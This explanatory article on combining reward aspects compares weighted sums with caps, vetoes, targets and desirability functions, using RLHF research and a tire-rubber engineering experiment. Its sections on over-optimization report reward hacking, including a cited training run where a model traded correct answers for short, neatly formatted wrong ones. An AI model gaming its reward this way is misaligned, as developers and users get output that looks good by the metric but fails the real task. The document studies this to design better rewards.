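# Targets and acceptable ranges instead of maximization when combining reward aspects

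## Combining several reward aspects, and how one of them gets over-optimized

Developers usually want an AI system to have several qualities at once. For example, a chatbot's answers should help the user, avoid harm and be a sensible length. But the training algorithm uses a single number per answer, the reward, so developers score each quality, or aspect, separately and combine the scores. Most commonly, they multiply each aspect's score by a fixed weight, add the results and train the system to maximize the total.

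Process engineers have long faced the same problem and have often solved it by setting a target or an acceptable range for each property of a chemical process's product. They then convert each property's value into a desirability score, from 0 for unacceptable to 1 for fully satisfactory. The formulas that George Derringer and Ronald Suich published in 1980 combine these scores by taking their geometric mean, so the overall desirability is 0 if any property is unacceptable. A related idea is satisficing, Herbert Simon's word for seeking an option that meets a set standard instead of the best one.

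### Training from a reward

In reinforcement learning, a system called the policy produces an output, a scoring procedure returns a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. In chess, the reward can be the real goal, a win. But nobody can write a formula for a good answer to a medical question, so language-model developers turned to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes its three steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

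The reward model gives each answer a score, and its training depends only on the difference between two answers' scores. A larger difference means a more confident prediction that people will choose the higher-scoring answer. The scores therefore have no natural zero and no upper limit.

Rubric rewards replace the single score with a checklist. A separate language model, the judge, reads an answer and decides whether it meets each criterion. In Lambert's example, a museum curator asks for five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. The rubric includes hard rules, such as exactly five artifacts from different cultures and periods, and softer principles, such as engaging language. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. The reward was the combined weight of the criteria the answer met, as a fraction of the total weight.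 Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those for avoiding a known pitfall 0.9.

Both kinds of reward fit the general form of a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here each r is an aspect's score and each w its weight. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe simply adding the rewards together as the general practice when training language models with several rewards. The algorithm they examine, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards. The model therefore learns only from differences within the group. If every answer earns the same total, it learns nothing from that group, whether all the answers were excellent or all of them failed.

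Most RLHF implementations, Lambert reports as of 2026, also include a KL penalty, a cost for moving the trained model's output probabilities away from those of the starting model. The algorithm then maximizes

reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL term averages, over the answers that the trained model produces, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each answer. It is zero when the models behave identically and large when the trained model often produces text that was very improbable at the start. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason for the penalty: a policy that maximizes a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The penalty restrains the total amount of change, however, and sets no level for any particular aspect. Some recent rubric training does without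 it.

### Over-optimization

A reward model is a proxy for what people want, and its scores can diverge from their actual preferences. Over-optimization means raising a proxy's score past the point where real quality stops improving and starts to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments cost too much to collect at the scale they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

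The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose with it for a while, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted simple curves to the decline, using a distance d equal to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. They optimized with ordinary reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

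Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

In these formulas β is a fitted constant, not the strength of the KL penalty. Roughly, α describes how fast quality improves at the start, and β how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole improvement is gone. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve from data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β and more training data also helped, so a better measurement postpones the decline. In this setup the KL penalty acted like early stopping, because the gold score at a given distance was the same with or without it. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

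They explain the fall using answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data, the reward model gives higher scores for length without limit, although beyond some point extra words add nothing. Gao and colleagues had seen this in related experiments, where optimized models wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been preferable. For an aspect of this kind, a target seems the natural remedy if someone can find its proxy point, the value beyond which raising the proxy lowers real quality.

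The experiment's gold standard was itself a model, so the results leave out any gap between that model and real people. The experiment also used a single learned score, so it could not test different ways of combining several. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), finds the same rise and fall in RLHF, in methods that skip the separate reward model, and in selection among finished answers. It attributes the pattern to the use of simplified proxies as such, not to faults in particular training runs.

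### How a surplus hides a failure

Another problem with adding up several aspects is compensation, where a surplus on one aspect makes up for a failure on another. Suppose a developer scores two answers for helpfulness and safety. A score of 10 is fully satisfactory on either aspect, but the helpfulness score has no upper limit. Answer A gets 6 for helpfulness and 6 for safety, while answer B gets 14 and 3. With equal weights of one half, A's total is 6.0 and B's is 8.5, so training favors the less safe answer, and the developer can't tell from the total that anything is wrong with B.

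A heavier weight on safety raises the helpfulness score needed to offset a safety failure. With three quarters of the weight on safety, B scores 5.75 and falls behind A. But an answer with 20 for helpfulness and the same 3 for safety scores 7.25 and beats A. As long as one aspect has no upper limit and its weight is above zero, a high enough score on it will always offset the failure.

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) observed compensation in a real training run. They trained a language model on mathematics problems with three equally weighted rewards, for a correct answer, the right format and a controlled length. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had shifted toward short, neatly formatted,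 wrong answers, which earn 2 points out of 3. The loss of accuracy lasted to the end of training. One of their models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, averaged 55.9% accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks before training and 37.5% after it, while its format compliance rose from 25.6% to 94.4%.

The developers wanted correct, well-formatted, short answers, and none of the three rewards measured these badly. In the case Gao and colleagues studied, by contrast, the proxy itself stopped tracking quality, so a remedy for one problem may not fix the other. Yuan and colleagues kept the sum but shifted its weights during training toward whichever aspect lagged, which brought average accuracy to 60.7% but somewhat reduced format compliance. A fair comparison should therefore include well-managed sums as well as naive ones.

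Choosing better fixed weights is difficult. Liu and colleagues found that when one aspect is much easier to improve than another, training often improves the easier one regardless of the weights. They had more success rewarding the easier aspect only once the harder one had passed a threshold.

Fixed weights also cannot select compromises where the curve of best available trade-offs bends inward, as Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. Suppose three policies score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two aspects. For any weights that add up to 1, at least one of the lopsided policies has a weighted sum of 0.5 or more, while the balanced policy has 0.4. Multiplying the scores instead gives the lopsided policies 0 and the balanced one 0.16.

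### Shape and combining rule

In these examples, the developer separately chooses a shape, which turns the raw value of a single aspect into a score, and a combining rule, which turns the scores into one reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) similarly separates a rubric's criteria from their aggregation. It notes that under the standard weighted sum, an answer that misses a critical criterion can recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones.

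The table lists the main options and applies the combining rules to answers A and B. The scores on both aspects are first capped at 10 and then divided by 10, which gives A 0.6 on both aspects and B 1.0 and 0.3.

| Decision | Option | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Linear | Every extra unit earns the same | Helpfulness of 14 earns more than 10 |
| Shape | Cap | Nothing further above a set level | Helpfulness of 14 earns the same as 10 |
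| Shape | Two-sided target | The score peaks at a set level and falls on both sides | Length scores best at 200 words |
| Shape | Floor | The aspect must reach a minimum level | Safety must reach 5 |
| Combining rule | Weighted sum (equal weights) | A surplus offsets a failure at a fixed rate | A 0.60, B 0.65 |
| Combining rule | Geometric mean | Offsetting gets harder as the weak score nears 0, and impossible at 0 | A 0.60, B 0.55 |
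| Combining rule | Minimum | Only the weakest score counts | A 0.60, B 0.30 |
| Combining rule | Veto (safety below 5) | A failure on a named aspect sets the whole reward to 0 | A 0.60, B 0 |

The geometric mean ranks the two answers correctly, but only by a small margin, and a high score on one aspect can still make up for a low score on another. If B's safety score had been 4 instead of 3, its geometric mean would have been 0.63 and B would have won again. Only a score of exactly 0 rules out compensation entirely, so much depends on where the developer sets the floor below which an aspect scores 0. Under a weighted sum, an answer that falls below the same floor loses only the points for that aspect.

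All of these rules appear in the language-model literature. Paunova (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, lists a weighted product alongside the sum and observes that the product heavily penalizes any single failure. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use a veto that sets the reward to 0 if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary rubric score by a set of pass-or-fail checks against known tricks, so one failed check reduces the reward to 0. *MetaRubric* (2026) combines several rules by taking the minimum of several assessments of each criterion, adding up the criteria with weights, and then capping the score for the whole answer.

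A floor can also work as a constraint on training instead of a score for each answer. Paunova describes Safe RLHF, a method that maximizes helpfulness while keeping expected harm below a limit. The limit applies to an average, so a few harmful answers can still pass if the rest are harmless enough.

Setting a target for a reward aspect requires a scale whose numbers have a known meaning. Word counts and test pass rates have one, but reward-model scores don't. A target of 7 on a learned helpfulness score means nothing until someone calibrates the score against human judgments. Even to compare reward models with one another, Gao and colleagues first had to shift the scores so that the starting model averaged 0.

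The distinction between shape and combining rule also clarifies what "bounded" means for a reward. It can mean that each aspect has a cap or that no aspect can make up for another, and the first does not imply the second. In the example, a cap of 10 on helpfulness cuts B's lead over A from 2.5 points to 0.5, but B still wins. The three rewards in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues all lay between 0 and 1, and accuracy still collapsed. Rubric scores behave the same way. On a checklist of one essential, two important and two optional criteria, with the weights used by Gunjal and colleagues, an answer that fails only the essential criterion earns 0.67, while one that meets only the essential criterion and one important criterion earns 0.57. A capped sum of pass-or-fail criteria rules out such reversals only if the essential criterion weighs more than all the others together.

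A cap limits how much an aspect can contribute to the reward, and the combining rule determines how far that contribution can make up for low scores on other aspects. A cap set too low leaves real improvements unrewarded, and if every answer in a group fails a veto, a method like GRPO has nothing to learn from. When do targets and acceptable ranges limit over-optimization better than a weighted sum?

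## Desirability functions in process engineering, with a worked example

Process engineers have worked with targets and acceptable ranges since the 1960s. According to HSU Hamburg, Edwin C. Harrington Jr. introduced the desirability function and its name in 1965, in the journal *Industrial Quality Control*. Emmerich and Deutz (2025), in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, explain the reasoning with the example of buying a car. Raising the top speed beyond about 180 km/h adds little to the buyer's satisfaction, because few trips allow such driving. A car that costs more than the budget is unacceptable however fast it is. A plain weighted sum of speed, price and fuel consumption accounts for neither the diminishing value of speed nor the limit on price.

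Derringer and Suich replaced Harrington's exponential curves with simpler ones in 1980, and most software now follows their version. Kuhn implemented it in the statistical language R (*The desirability Package*, 2016). Bartz-Beielstein added a Python version (*Multi-Objective Optimization and Hyperparameter Tuning With Desirability Functions*, 2025), which can also be used to tune the settings of machine-learning models.

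Desirability functions are common in industry. *Multiple responses*, in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes them as one of the most widely used ways to optimize a process with several outcomes. Rannetbauer, Hubmer and colleagues (2025) say the same in *A Practical Guide to Optimizing Industrial Thermal Spraying through Comparative Multi-Objective Optimization*, a study from the steel industry, and credit the method's simplicity. They also count the weighted sum among the most widely used techniques, for the same reason. This popularity shows that engineers find desirability functions practical, but it doesn't show that using them leads to better products.

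### From experiments to a single score

In process engineering, the aspects are measured properties of a product, which engineers call responses. Engineers first run planned experiments that vary the ingredients or machine settings, and fit an equation that predicts each property from these inputs. Next, they choose a desirability function for each property. Finally, they search for the inputs whose predicted properties have the highest overall desirability.

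Rannetbauer and colleagues, for example, wanted better settings for a spray gun that coats steel-mill equipment with tungsten carbide. They could adjust five inputs, including the powder feed rate and the distance to the surface. From earlier experiments, they had equations to predict eight outcomes, including the coating's hardness and porosity and the share of powder that sticks. Each equation only approximates the real outcome, so a search can exploit its errors, much as a language model can exploit a reward model's. NIST therefore stresses doing confirmatory runs at the chosen settings.

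Derringer and Suich's functions cover three kinds of goal. In the table, Y is the property's value, L and U are the lowest and highest acceptable values, and T is the target.

| Goal | Score of 0 | Score in between | Score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize | Y below L | ((Y − L) / (T − L))^s | Y above T |
| Minimize | Y above U | ((U − Y) / (U − T))^s | Y below T |
| Hit a target | Y below L or above U | ((Y − L) / (T − L))^s below the target, ((U − Y) / (U − T))^t above it | Y equal to T |

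The function for maximizing thus combines a floor at L with a cap at T. Some software also has a goal for properties that only need to stay within limits. In Stat-Ease's *Desirability Details*, such a property scores 1 anywhere inside its range and 0 outside, so it can only rule options out.

The exponents s and t set how fast the score rises toward the target. Suppose a property has a floor of 120 and a target of 170. A value of 145, exactly halfway, scores 0.5 with an exponent of 1. With an exponent of 0.5 it scores 0.71, and with an exponent of 2 only 0.25. An exponent below 1 gives a concave curve, which climbs steeply from the floor and then flattens, so a modest value already scores well. An exponent above 1 gives a convex curve, and only values near the target earn much. (NIST has the words "convex" and "concave" the wrong way round, and Rannetbauer and colleagues repeat the slip.)

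With k properties, the overall desirability is

D = (d₁ × d₂ × … × dₖ)^(1/k)

and engineers can give a property more influence by raising its score to a power, its weight, before multiplying. For Derringer and Suich's curves this has the same effect as changing the exponent: doubling a property's weight and doubling its exponents lead to the same ranking of products. A team that adjusts both is turning one dial twice.

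Rannetbauer and colleagues prefer the geometric mean to the ordinary average because it is more sensitive to a single poor score. Taking logarithms shows why. Maximizing D is equivalent to maximizing the sum of the scores' logarithms, a form that also appears in log-sigmoid rewards for language models. A score's logarithm falls without limit as the score approaches 0, but it cannot rise above 0 because scores are capped at 1. Without the cap, raising one score from 1 to 2 would fully offset halving another.

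Industry also uses alternatives to the geometric mean. *Distribution of Desirability Index in Multicriteria Optimization using Desirability Functions* (Govaerts and Le Bailly de Tilleghem, 2005) lists the geometric mean, the weighted average and the minimum as the most common choices. Emmerich and Deutz describe a hybrid that adds a multiple of the average to a multiple of the lowest score and rejects any option with a score of 0.

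### Harrington's curves

Harrington's original functions have no sharp corners. For a property to be maximized, the score is

d = exp(−exp(−(b₀ + b₁Y)))

which follows an S-shaped curve from near 0 to near 1. To set the constants, an engineer picks two values of the property and decides what score each deserves. Mersmann's R code then solves for b₀ and b₁. For a property to be minimized, Govaerts and Le Bailly de Tilleghem give the score as 1 minus the same expression.

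For a property with a target, Harrington used

d = exp(−|Y′|ⁿ)

where Y′ is the property on a new scale. Trautmann, Steuer and Mersmann, in *harrington2.R*, calculate it as (2Y − (U + L)) / (U − L), so that the lower limit becomes −1, the midpoint 0 and the upper limit 1. At either limit the score is 1/e, or about 0.37. According to *harrington2*, the manual page for that code, an exponent n above 1 makes the curve smooth around the target, while an exponent below 1 already penalizes small deviations.

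The two families score values outside the acceptable range differently. If the acceptable hardness of a rubber runs from 60 to 75, a sample at 77.5 scores 0 under Derringer and Suich's rule but 0.26 under Harrington's with n = 1. Harrington's curves are exponential and never reach 0, so no single property can force the overall score to 0, and a product outside its limits can still have a respectable overall score.

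### The tire-tread experiment

Derringer and Suich demonstrated their method on a rubber compound for tire treads. The experiment varied three ingredients: silica, which strengthens the rubber; a silane agent, which bonds the silica to the rubber; and sulfur, which links the rubber's molecules during heating. NIST reprints the results of all 20 runs. Eight runs combined high and low levels of the ingredients, six set one ingredient beyond its high or low level and kept the other two at their middle levels, and six repeated the recipe with all three at their middle levels.

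The experimenters measured four properties for each run. NIST gives the acceptable ranges but not the values above which more abrasion resistance or modulus no longer increases desirability. TIBCO's *Special Topics Example 1*, a software tutorial on the same data, gives these values as 170 for abrasion resistance and 1,300 for modulus.

| Property | What it measures | Score of 0 | Score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
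| Abrasion index | Resistance to wear | 120 or less | 170 or more |
| Modulus | Stiffness when stretched | 1,000 or less | 1,300 or more |
| Elongation at break (%) | Stretch before snapping | 400 or less, or 600 or more | 500 |
| Hardness | Resistance to indentation | 60 or less, or 75 or more | 67.5 |

SigmaXL's *Historical DOE Analyze*, another software tutorial, describes the abrasion floor of 120 as a specification limit, below which the compound is unacceptable. The upper limit of 170 reflects a practical decision to treat higher values as no better. Hardness needs a two-sided target because soft rubber wears quickly and hard rubber loses its grip on wet roads.

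All the exponents are 1, so the scores are straight lines:

- abrasion: (Y − 120) / 50
- modulus: (Y − 1,000) / 300
- elongation: 1 − |Y − 500| / 100
- hardness: 1 − |Y − 67.5| / 7.5

### The same runs under three scoring rules

We can separate the effect of the cap from the effect of the combining rule by scoring the runs in three ways. The uncapped sum adds the four scores without limits, so abrasion and modulus can score above 1 and any property can score below 0. The capped sum first limits each score to between 0 and 1. The geometric mean uses the same limited scores but multiplies them. The table shows five of the 20 runs.

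| Run | Abrasion | Modulus | Elongation | Hardness | Uncapped sum | Capped sum | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 198 | 2,294 | 240 (fails) | 74.5 | 4.34 | 2.07 | 0 |
| 10 | 154 | 1,690 | 260 (fails) | 70.0 | 2.25 | 2.35 | 0 |
| 13 | 116 (fails) | 2,184 | 520 | 65.0 | 5.33 | 2.47 | 0 |
| 17 | 140 | 1,145 | 430 | 68.0 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 0.48 |
| 18 | 142 | 1,090 | 430 | 68.0 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 0.44 |

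Under the uncapped sum, run 13 ranks first of the 20 runs, although its rubber wears too fast to be acceptable. Its modulus of 2,184, far above the useful level of 1,300, supplies 3.95 of the run's 5.33 points. A cap should remove this kind of surplus, and here it lowers the modulus score to 1.

Run 13 still comes first under the capped sum. It scores 0.40 lower than run 17 on abrasion and 0.27 lower on hardness, but 0.52 higher on modulus and 0.50 higher on elongation. No score is excessive any more, but ordinary gains on two properties still outweigh an unacceptable result on another. Run 17 ranks only seventh, and each of the six runs above it falls outside one of the ranges.

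The geometric mean ranks run 17 first, with a score of 0.48. Only runs 17 and 18 lie inside every range, and the other 18 runs score 0. Removing the upper cap would not change the choice, since neither acceptable run reaches a cap. On these data, the combining rule therefore determines whether the winner is acceptable, and the cap only reduces the margin of an unacceptable winner.

A capped sum with a veto would also choose run 17, which scores 2.12 against 1.97 for run 18. The geometric mean's advantage here therefore comes from giving a product zero overall when any one of its scores is zero, not from how it balances the scores of acceptable products. The minimum rule ties the two acceptable runs, because the lowest score of each is 0.30.

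Setting a lower limit on scores can even do harm when the scores are added. Suppose abrasion and modulus have no upper limit, but no score may fall below 0. Run 4 then has the highest total, 5.94 points, although its elongation of 240 is far below the minimum of 400. On the open scale, this shortfall would have subtracted 1.6 points. With the lower limit, the run gets no credit for elongation but loses no points either. Clipping reward components to a fixed interval before adding them removes the penalty for severe failures along with the credit for large surpluses.

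Run 19 misses the elongation range by 10 points and run 5 fails on three properties, but both have an overall desirability of 0, so the score doesn't show that run 19 is closer to acceptable. Kuhn's package lets users replace zeros with a small positive number when many properties make an acceptable product hard to find. Harrington's curves avoid these zeros. If they are set to score 1/e at the floors for abrasion and modulus and 0.95 at the upper values, with n = 1 for elongation and hardness, run 17 still comes first, with 0.72, and run 18 second, with 0.70. But run 19 now scores 0.67 and run 13 scores 0.64. The order is right here, but Harrington's curves don't guarantee that a run within every range will outrank one that misses a range.

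Measurement error also affects the result. Runs 15 to 20 all used the same middle recipe, yet two pass and four score 0. Their elongation ranged from 380 to 430 and averaged exactly 400, the edge of the acceptable range, so the success of run 17 is partly luck. The recipe's overall desirability is 0 if engineers average the six sets of measurements before scoring, and 0.15 if they score each run and then average the scores. The same choice arises with fitted equations. The usual practice is to score the predicted average product, but Govaerts and Le Bailly de Tilleghem point out that maximizing the average score generally leads to different settings.

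One experiment on rubber cannot show how often a sum goes wrong. In *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, Frommann (2026) avoided experimental noise by using two trade-off curves with known formulas. He varied each method's preference setting in 99 steps and recorded which compromise it selected. On the curve that bent inward, the weighted sum chose only the two extremes, as the argument by Lu and colleagues predicts, while the geometric mean of desirability scores reached compromises in between. Frommann partly attributes this to his scoring, which assigns 0 to the worst value of either criterion and so gives both extremes a geometric mean of 0. The only sums he tested were linear, and sums with curved penalties can behave differently.

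### The best predicted compound

Choosing among finished runs only checks the scoring rules. In practice, engineers use the fitted equations to search between the tested recipes for a better one. NIST's best recipe has slightly less silica, slightly more silane and clearly less sulfur than the middle recipe. Its overall desirability is 0.596.

| Property | Predicted value | Desirability reported by NIST |
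|---|---|---|
| Abrasion index | 136.4 | 0.34 |
| Modulus | 1,571 | 1.0 |
| Elongation at break | 450.6 | 0.49 |
| Hardness | 69.3 | 0.76 |

Recalculating from the predicted values gives 0.33, 1.0, 0.51 and 0.77, with an overall score of 0.597, so the differences are negligible. All four properties are within their ranges. The modulus is well above 1,300, but the excess does not raise the score.

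Derringer and Suich's own optimum, from different fitted equations, had an overall desirability of 0.583. In SigmaXL's reconstruction of it, the modulus is exactly 1,300, the level above which more stiffness adds no desirability. Elongation scores 0.66 and hardness 0.93, but abrasion, at a predicted 129.4, scores only 0.19. Maximizing the geometric mean thus produced a compound barely above the minimum for abrasion in return for good results on the other properties. An engineer who finds 129 too low has to raise the minimum or give abrasion more weight.

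Both NIST and TIBCO report that the overall score changes little near the optimum, so small mixing errors should not matter much. The predictions are less reliable. SigmaXL's 95% interval for the modulus runs from 990 to 1,610, which extends below the floor of 1,000, and NIST warns that the equation for modulus fits poorly.

In the tire experiment the properties conflict, and no recipe comes close to satisfying all of them. In Kuhn's example, a chemical reaction, it is possible to come close. The aim was to raise the percentage of material converted from a floor of 80 toward 97 while keeping a second property, thermal activity, near 57.5 and between 55 and 60. At the middle settings both scores were about 0.06. The best settings within the tested limits gave a conversion of 95.1% and an activity of 57.5, for an overall desirability of 0.94. When Kuhn let the search go slightly beyond the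 tested region, overall desirability reached 1. At that point, changing either property could not raise the score further, whereas a weighted sum would still have rewarded more conversion. However, this result relies on the equations' predictions in a region where there were no data.

### Goal programming and quadratic loss

Other industrial tools also work with targets but penalize distance from them instead of awarding a score. Goal programming, which dates from the 1950s, gives each property i a goal tᵢ and splits any deviation into a shortfall nᵢ and an overshoot pᵢ:

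fᵢ(x) + nᵢ − pᵢ = tᵢ

Here fᵢ(x) is the value of the property at settings x, and neither deviation can be negative. Emmerich and Deutz connect the method with satisficing, because it aims to meet the goals and not to exceed them. A common version looks for the settings that minimize the weighted total of relative shortfalls,

w₁(n₁/t₁) + w₂(n₂/t₂) + … + wₖ(nₖ/tₖ)

Exceeding a goal does not improve the total in this formula. If an overshoot is also harmful, the engineer adds pᵢ to the total. Another version minimizes only the largest weighted shortfall. Emmerich and Deutz recommend this version when balance across the goals is critical.

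These versions select different compounds from the tire data. Suppose the goals are 170, 1,300, 500 and 67.5, with equal weights, and overshoots count for elongation and hardness. Run 12 then has the smallest total deviation, 0.392, just ahead of run 13 with 0.395. But run 12 has an elongation of 380, which is below the acceptable range, and a hardness of 75, which is right at the limit. Minimizing the largest deviation instead selects run 18, with 0.16, followed by run 17 with 0.18. Minimizing the total deviation can therefore select an unacceptable compound even when no goal rewards excess.

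The Japanese engineer Genichi Taguchi proposed a loss that grows with the square of the distance from a nominal value m:

loss = k(Y − m)²

The constant k converts the deviation into a cost, and a manufacturer can set it from the cost of an item exactly at the tolerance limit. Taguchi objected to treating everything inside the limits as equally good. If the loss for hardness is 1 at the limits of 60 and 75, a sample at 74.9 has a loss of 0.97 and one at 75.1 has a loss of 1.03, though only the first would pass a pass-or-fail inspection. A sample at the nominal 67.5 has no loss.

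When squared penalties are summed, a property on target adds a loss of 0, the lowest possible, and one large miss adds far more than several small ones. In the tire data, the same penalty can be applied to shortfalls in abrasion and modulus, measured from 170 and 1,300 and scaled so that the loss is 1 at each property's floor. Run 17 then has the lowest total loss, at 1.12, followed by run 18 at 1.30 and run 13 at 1.32. An ordinary sum can therefore rank an acceptable compound first if the penalties curve steeply enough, but it doesn't guarantee this. A compound with an unacceptable abrasion index of 119 and ideal values for everything else would have a loss of 1.04 and rank ahead of run 17.

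## What engineers have found wrong with desirability functions

Choosing the limits of a desirability function takes judgment. Steuer (1999), in *Multi-Criteria-Optimisation and Desirability Indices*, notes that a statistician cannot tell good weights from bad ones and must work closely with a product expert. Even experts may disagree about the limits by a few units, which can be enough to change which option ranks first.

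### Sensitivity to the limits

In the tire experiment, only two runs were inside every range, and run 17 ranked first because it scored higher than the other. Run 13 scored 0 because its abrasion index of 116 was below the floor of 120. The table shows how the overall desirability of runs 13 and 17 changes if the company accepts lower abrasion resistance and changes nothing else.

| Abrasion floor | Run 13 | Run 17 | Best of the 20 runs |
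|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0 | 0.48 | 17 |
| 110 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 17 |
| 105 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 13 |
| 100 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 13 |

The switch comes at a floor of about 108. Lowering the floor admits run 13, but it also weakens the influence of abrasion on the ranking. With a floor of 120, an improvement from 130 to 135 raises the abrasion score by half, from 0.2 to 0.3. With a floor of 100, the same improvement raises it by a sixth, from 0.43 to 0.50. The geometric mean depends on these ratios, so moving a floor also changes the rate at which one property can make up for another.

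Other limits matter less. Lowering the elongation floor from 400 to 370 raises the number of acceptable runs from two to seven, including all six repeats of the middle recipe, but run 17 still ranks first. An engineer can find out which limits matter only by repeating the calculation with several plausible values.

The score also means little without the limits. Harrington labeled scores of 0.8 and above "excellent" and scores below 0.3 unacceptable. But in the table, run 17 goes from 0.48 to 0.53 although the rubber is the same. Stat-Ease's *Desirability Function* advises users not to chase a high score, because its value depends completely on how close the limits are to the best achievable result.

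### Flat regions and corners

With the original limits, 18 of the 20 tire runs have an overall desirability of 0. Because these recipes all score the same, their scores give no indication of which direction leads to an acceptable one. Steuer shows that the acceptable settings can also form separate regions. Suppose a property equals the square of a dial's setting, with a target of 4 and an acceptable range of 1 to 9. The score peaks at settings of 2 and −2 and is 0 between −1 and 1. A search that starts at 0.5 and follows the score's slope stays at 0.5, because the slope there is 0.

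Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. Suppose 10% of a language model's answers meet every floor, the same rate as in the tire data, and the rest score 0. If GRPO samples eight answers to a prompt and all eight score 0, the model learns nothing from that prompt. The chance of this is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If only 1% of answers meet every floor, the chance is 92%.

Replacing each 0 with a small positive number, as Kuhn's package allows, solves part of the problem. With 0.01 in place of 0, run 19, which fails on one property, scores 0.24, and run 5, which fails on three, scores 0.02. Fixing a failure now raises the score, which can guide a search. But an elongation of 240 still scores the same 0.01 as one of 390, so moving closer to the acceptable range doesn't raise the score. Harrington's curves do reward such progress, but as a result they sometimes rank an unacceptable product above an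 acceptable one.

Derringer and Suich's curves also have corners. The hardness score rises steadily up to 67.5 and then falls at the same rate, so its slope changes abruptly at the point the search is meant to find. Many search methods rely on a smoothly changing slope. Steuer reports that in 1996 Del Castillo, Montgomery and McCarville replaced each corner with a short piece of a fourth-degree polynomial. JMP, a statistics program, does not use the Derringer–Suich curves because its search algorithm does not always work well with them. *Nondifferentiable Desirability Functions* (Akteke-Öztürk, 2025) keeps the corners and uses a search method that does not need slopes.

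Smoothing the corners still leaves separate regions of acceptable settings, so a search that relies on smoothness can end on the lower of two peaks. The program STAVEX checked a grid of settings because of the corners. A grid search can also handle several peaks, but it takes too long when there are many variables. Steuer recommends simulated annealing, a search that sometimes accepts a worse setting so that it can leave a minor peak.

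### Judging a product by its worst property

The geometric mean can select a product that barely passes on one property, as Derringer and Suich's own optimum did with an abrasion score of 0.19. Kim and Lin (2000), in *Simultaneous optimization of mechanical properties of steel by maximizing exponential desirability functions*, proposed an alternative that maximizes the lowest score. They also simplified the choice of curve:

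d = (eᵗ − e^(t|z|)) / (eᵗ − 1)

Here z is the distance from the target, scaled so that it is 0 at the target and 1 at the limit, and t sets the curvature. A property halfway to the limit scores 0.73 with t = 2 and 0.27 with t = −2. At t = 0 the formula becomes a straight line, 1 − |z|. Kim and Lin's approach works with any form of fitted equation and with properties that vary together.

NIST's tire equations show what this rule changes. The recipe with the highest geometric mean scores lowest on abrasion, at 0.33. Reducing silica from −0.10 to −0.2 and increasing silane from 0.15 to 0.5, on the experiment's coded scale, raises the predicted abrasion index to 141.4.

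| Recipe | Abrasion | Modulus | Elongation | Hardness | Lowest score | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's optimum | 0.33 | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| More silane | 0.43 | 1.0 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

The second recipe lowers the hardness score by a third to raise abrasion by 0.10, and whether that is a good exchange depends on the tire. Also, under the minimum rule, only an improvement in the worst property raises the overall score, so a product with scores of 0.3, 1, 1 and 1 rates no higher than one that scores 0.3 on everything.

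### The average outcome and the average score

So far each setting of the dials has had one result, but results vary in real processes. Their average can be on target even when no single item is. Suppose a property has a target of 1 and an acceptable range of 0 to 2, and half the items come out at 0 and half at 2. The average is 1, so the desirability of the average outcome is 1. But each item is at a limit and scores 0, so the average desirability is 0.

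In symbols, where Y stands for the properties and x for the settings, engineers can maximize either of two quantities:

- the desirability of the average outcome, D(E[Y | x])
- the average desirability of the outcomes, E[D(Y | x)]

Harrington, Derringer and Suich all calculated the overall desirability, D, from the average values of the properties. In a 2000 paper, Steuer proposed using the average of D itself as the properties vary. The two results are generally equal only when D is a straight-line function of the properties. A plain weighted sum meets this condition, but a score with caps, targets or a geometric mean doesn't.

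Steuer estimated the average desirability by simulating many items at every setting, a slow procedure with several properties and many possible settings. Govaerts and Le Bailly de Tilleghem (2005), in *Uncertainty Propagation in Multiresponse Optimization using a Desirability Index*, replaced the simulation with an approximation. For a single property it is

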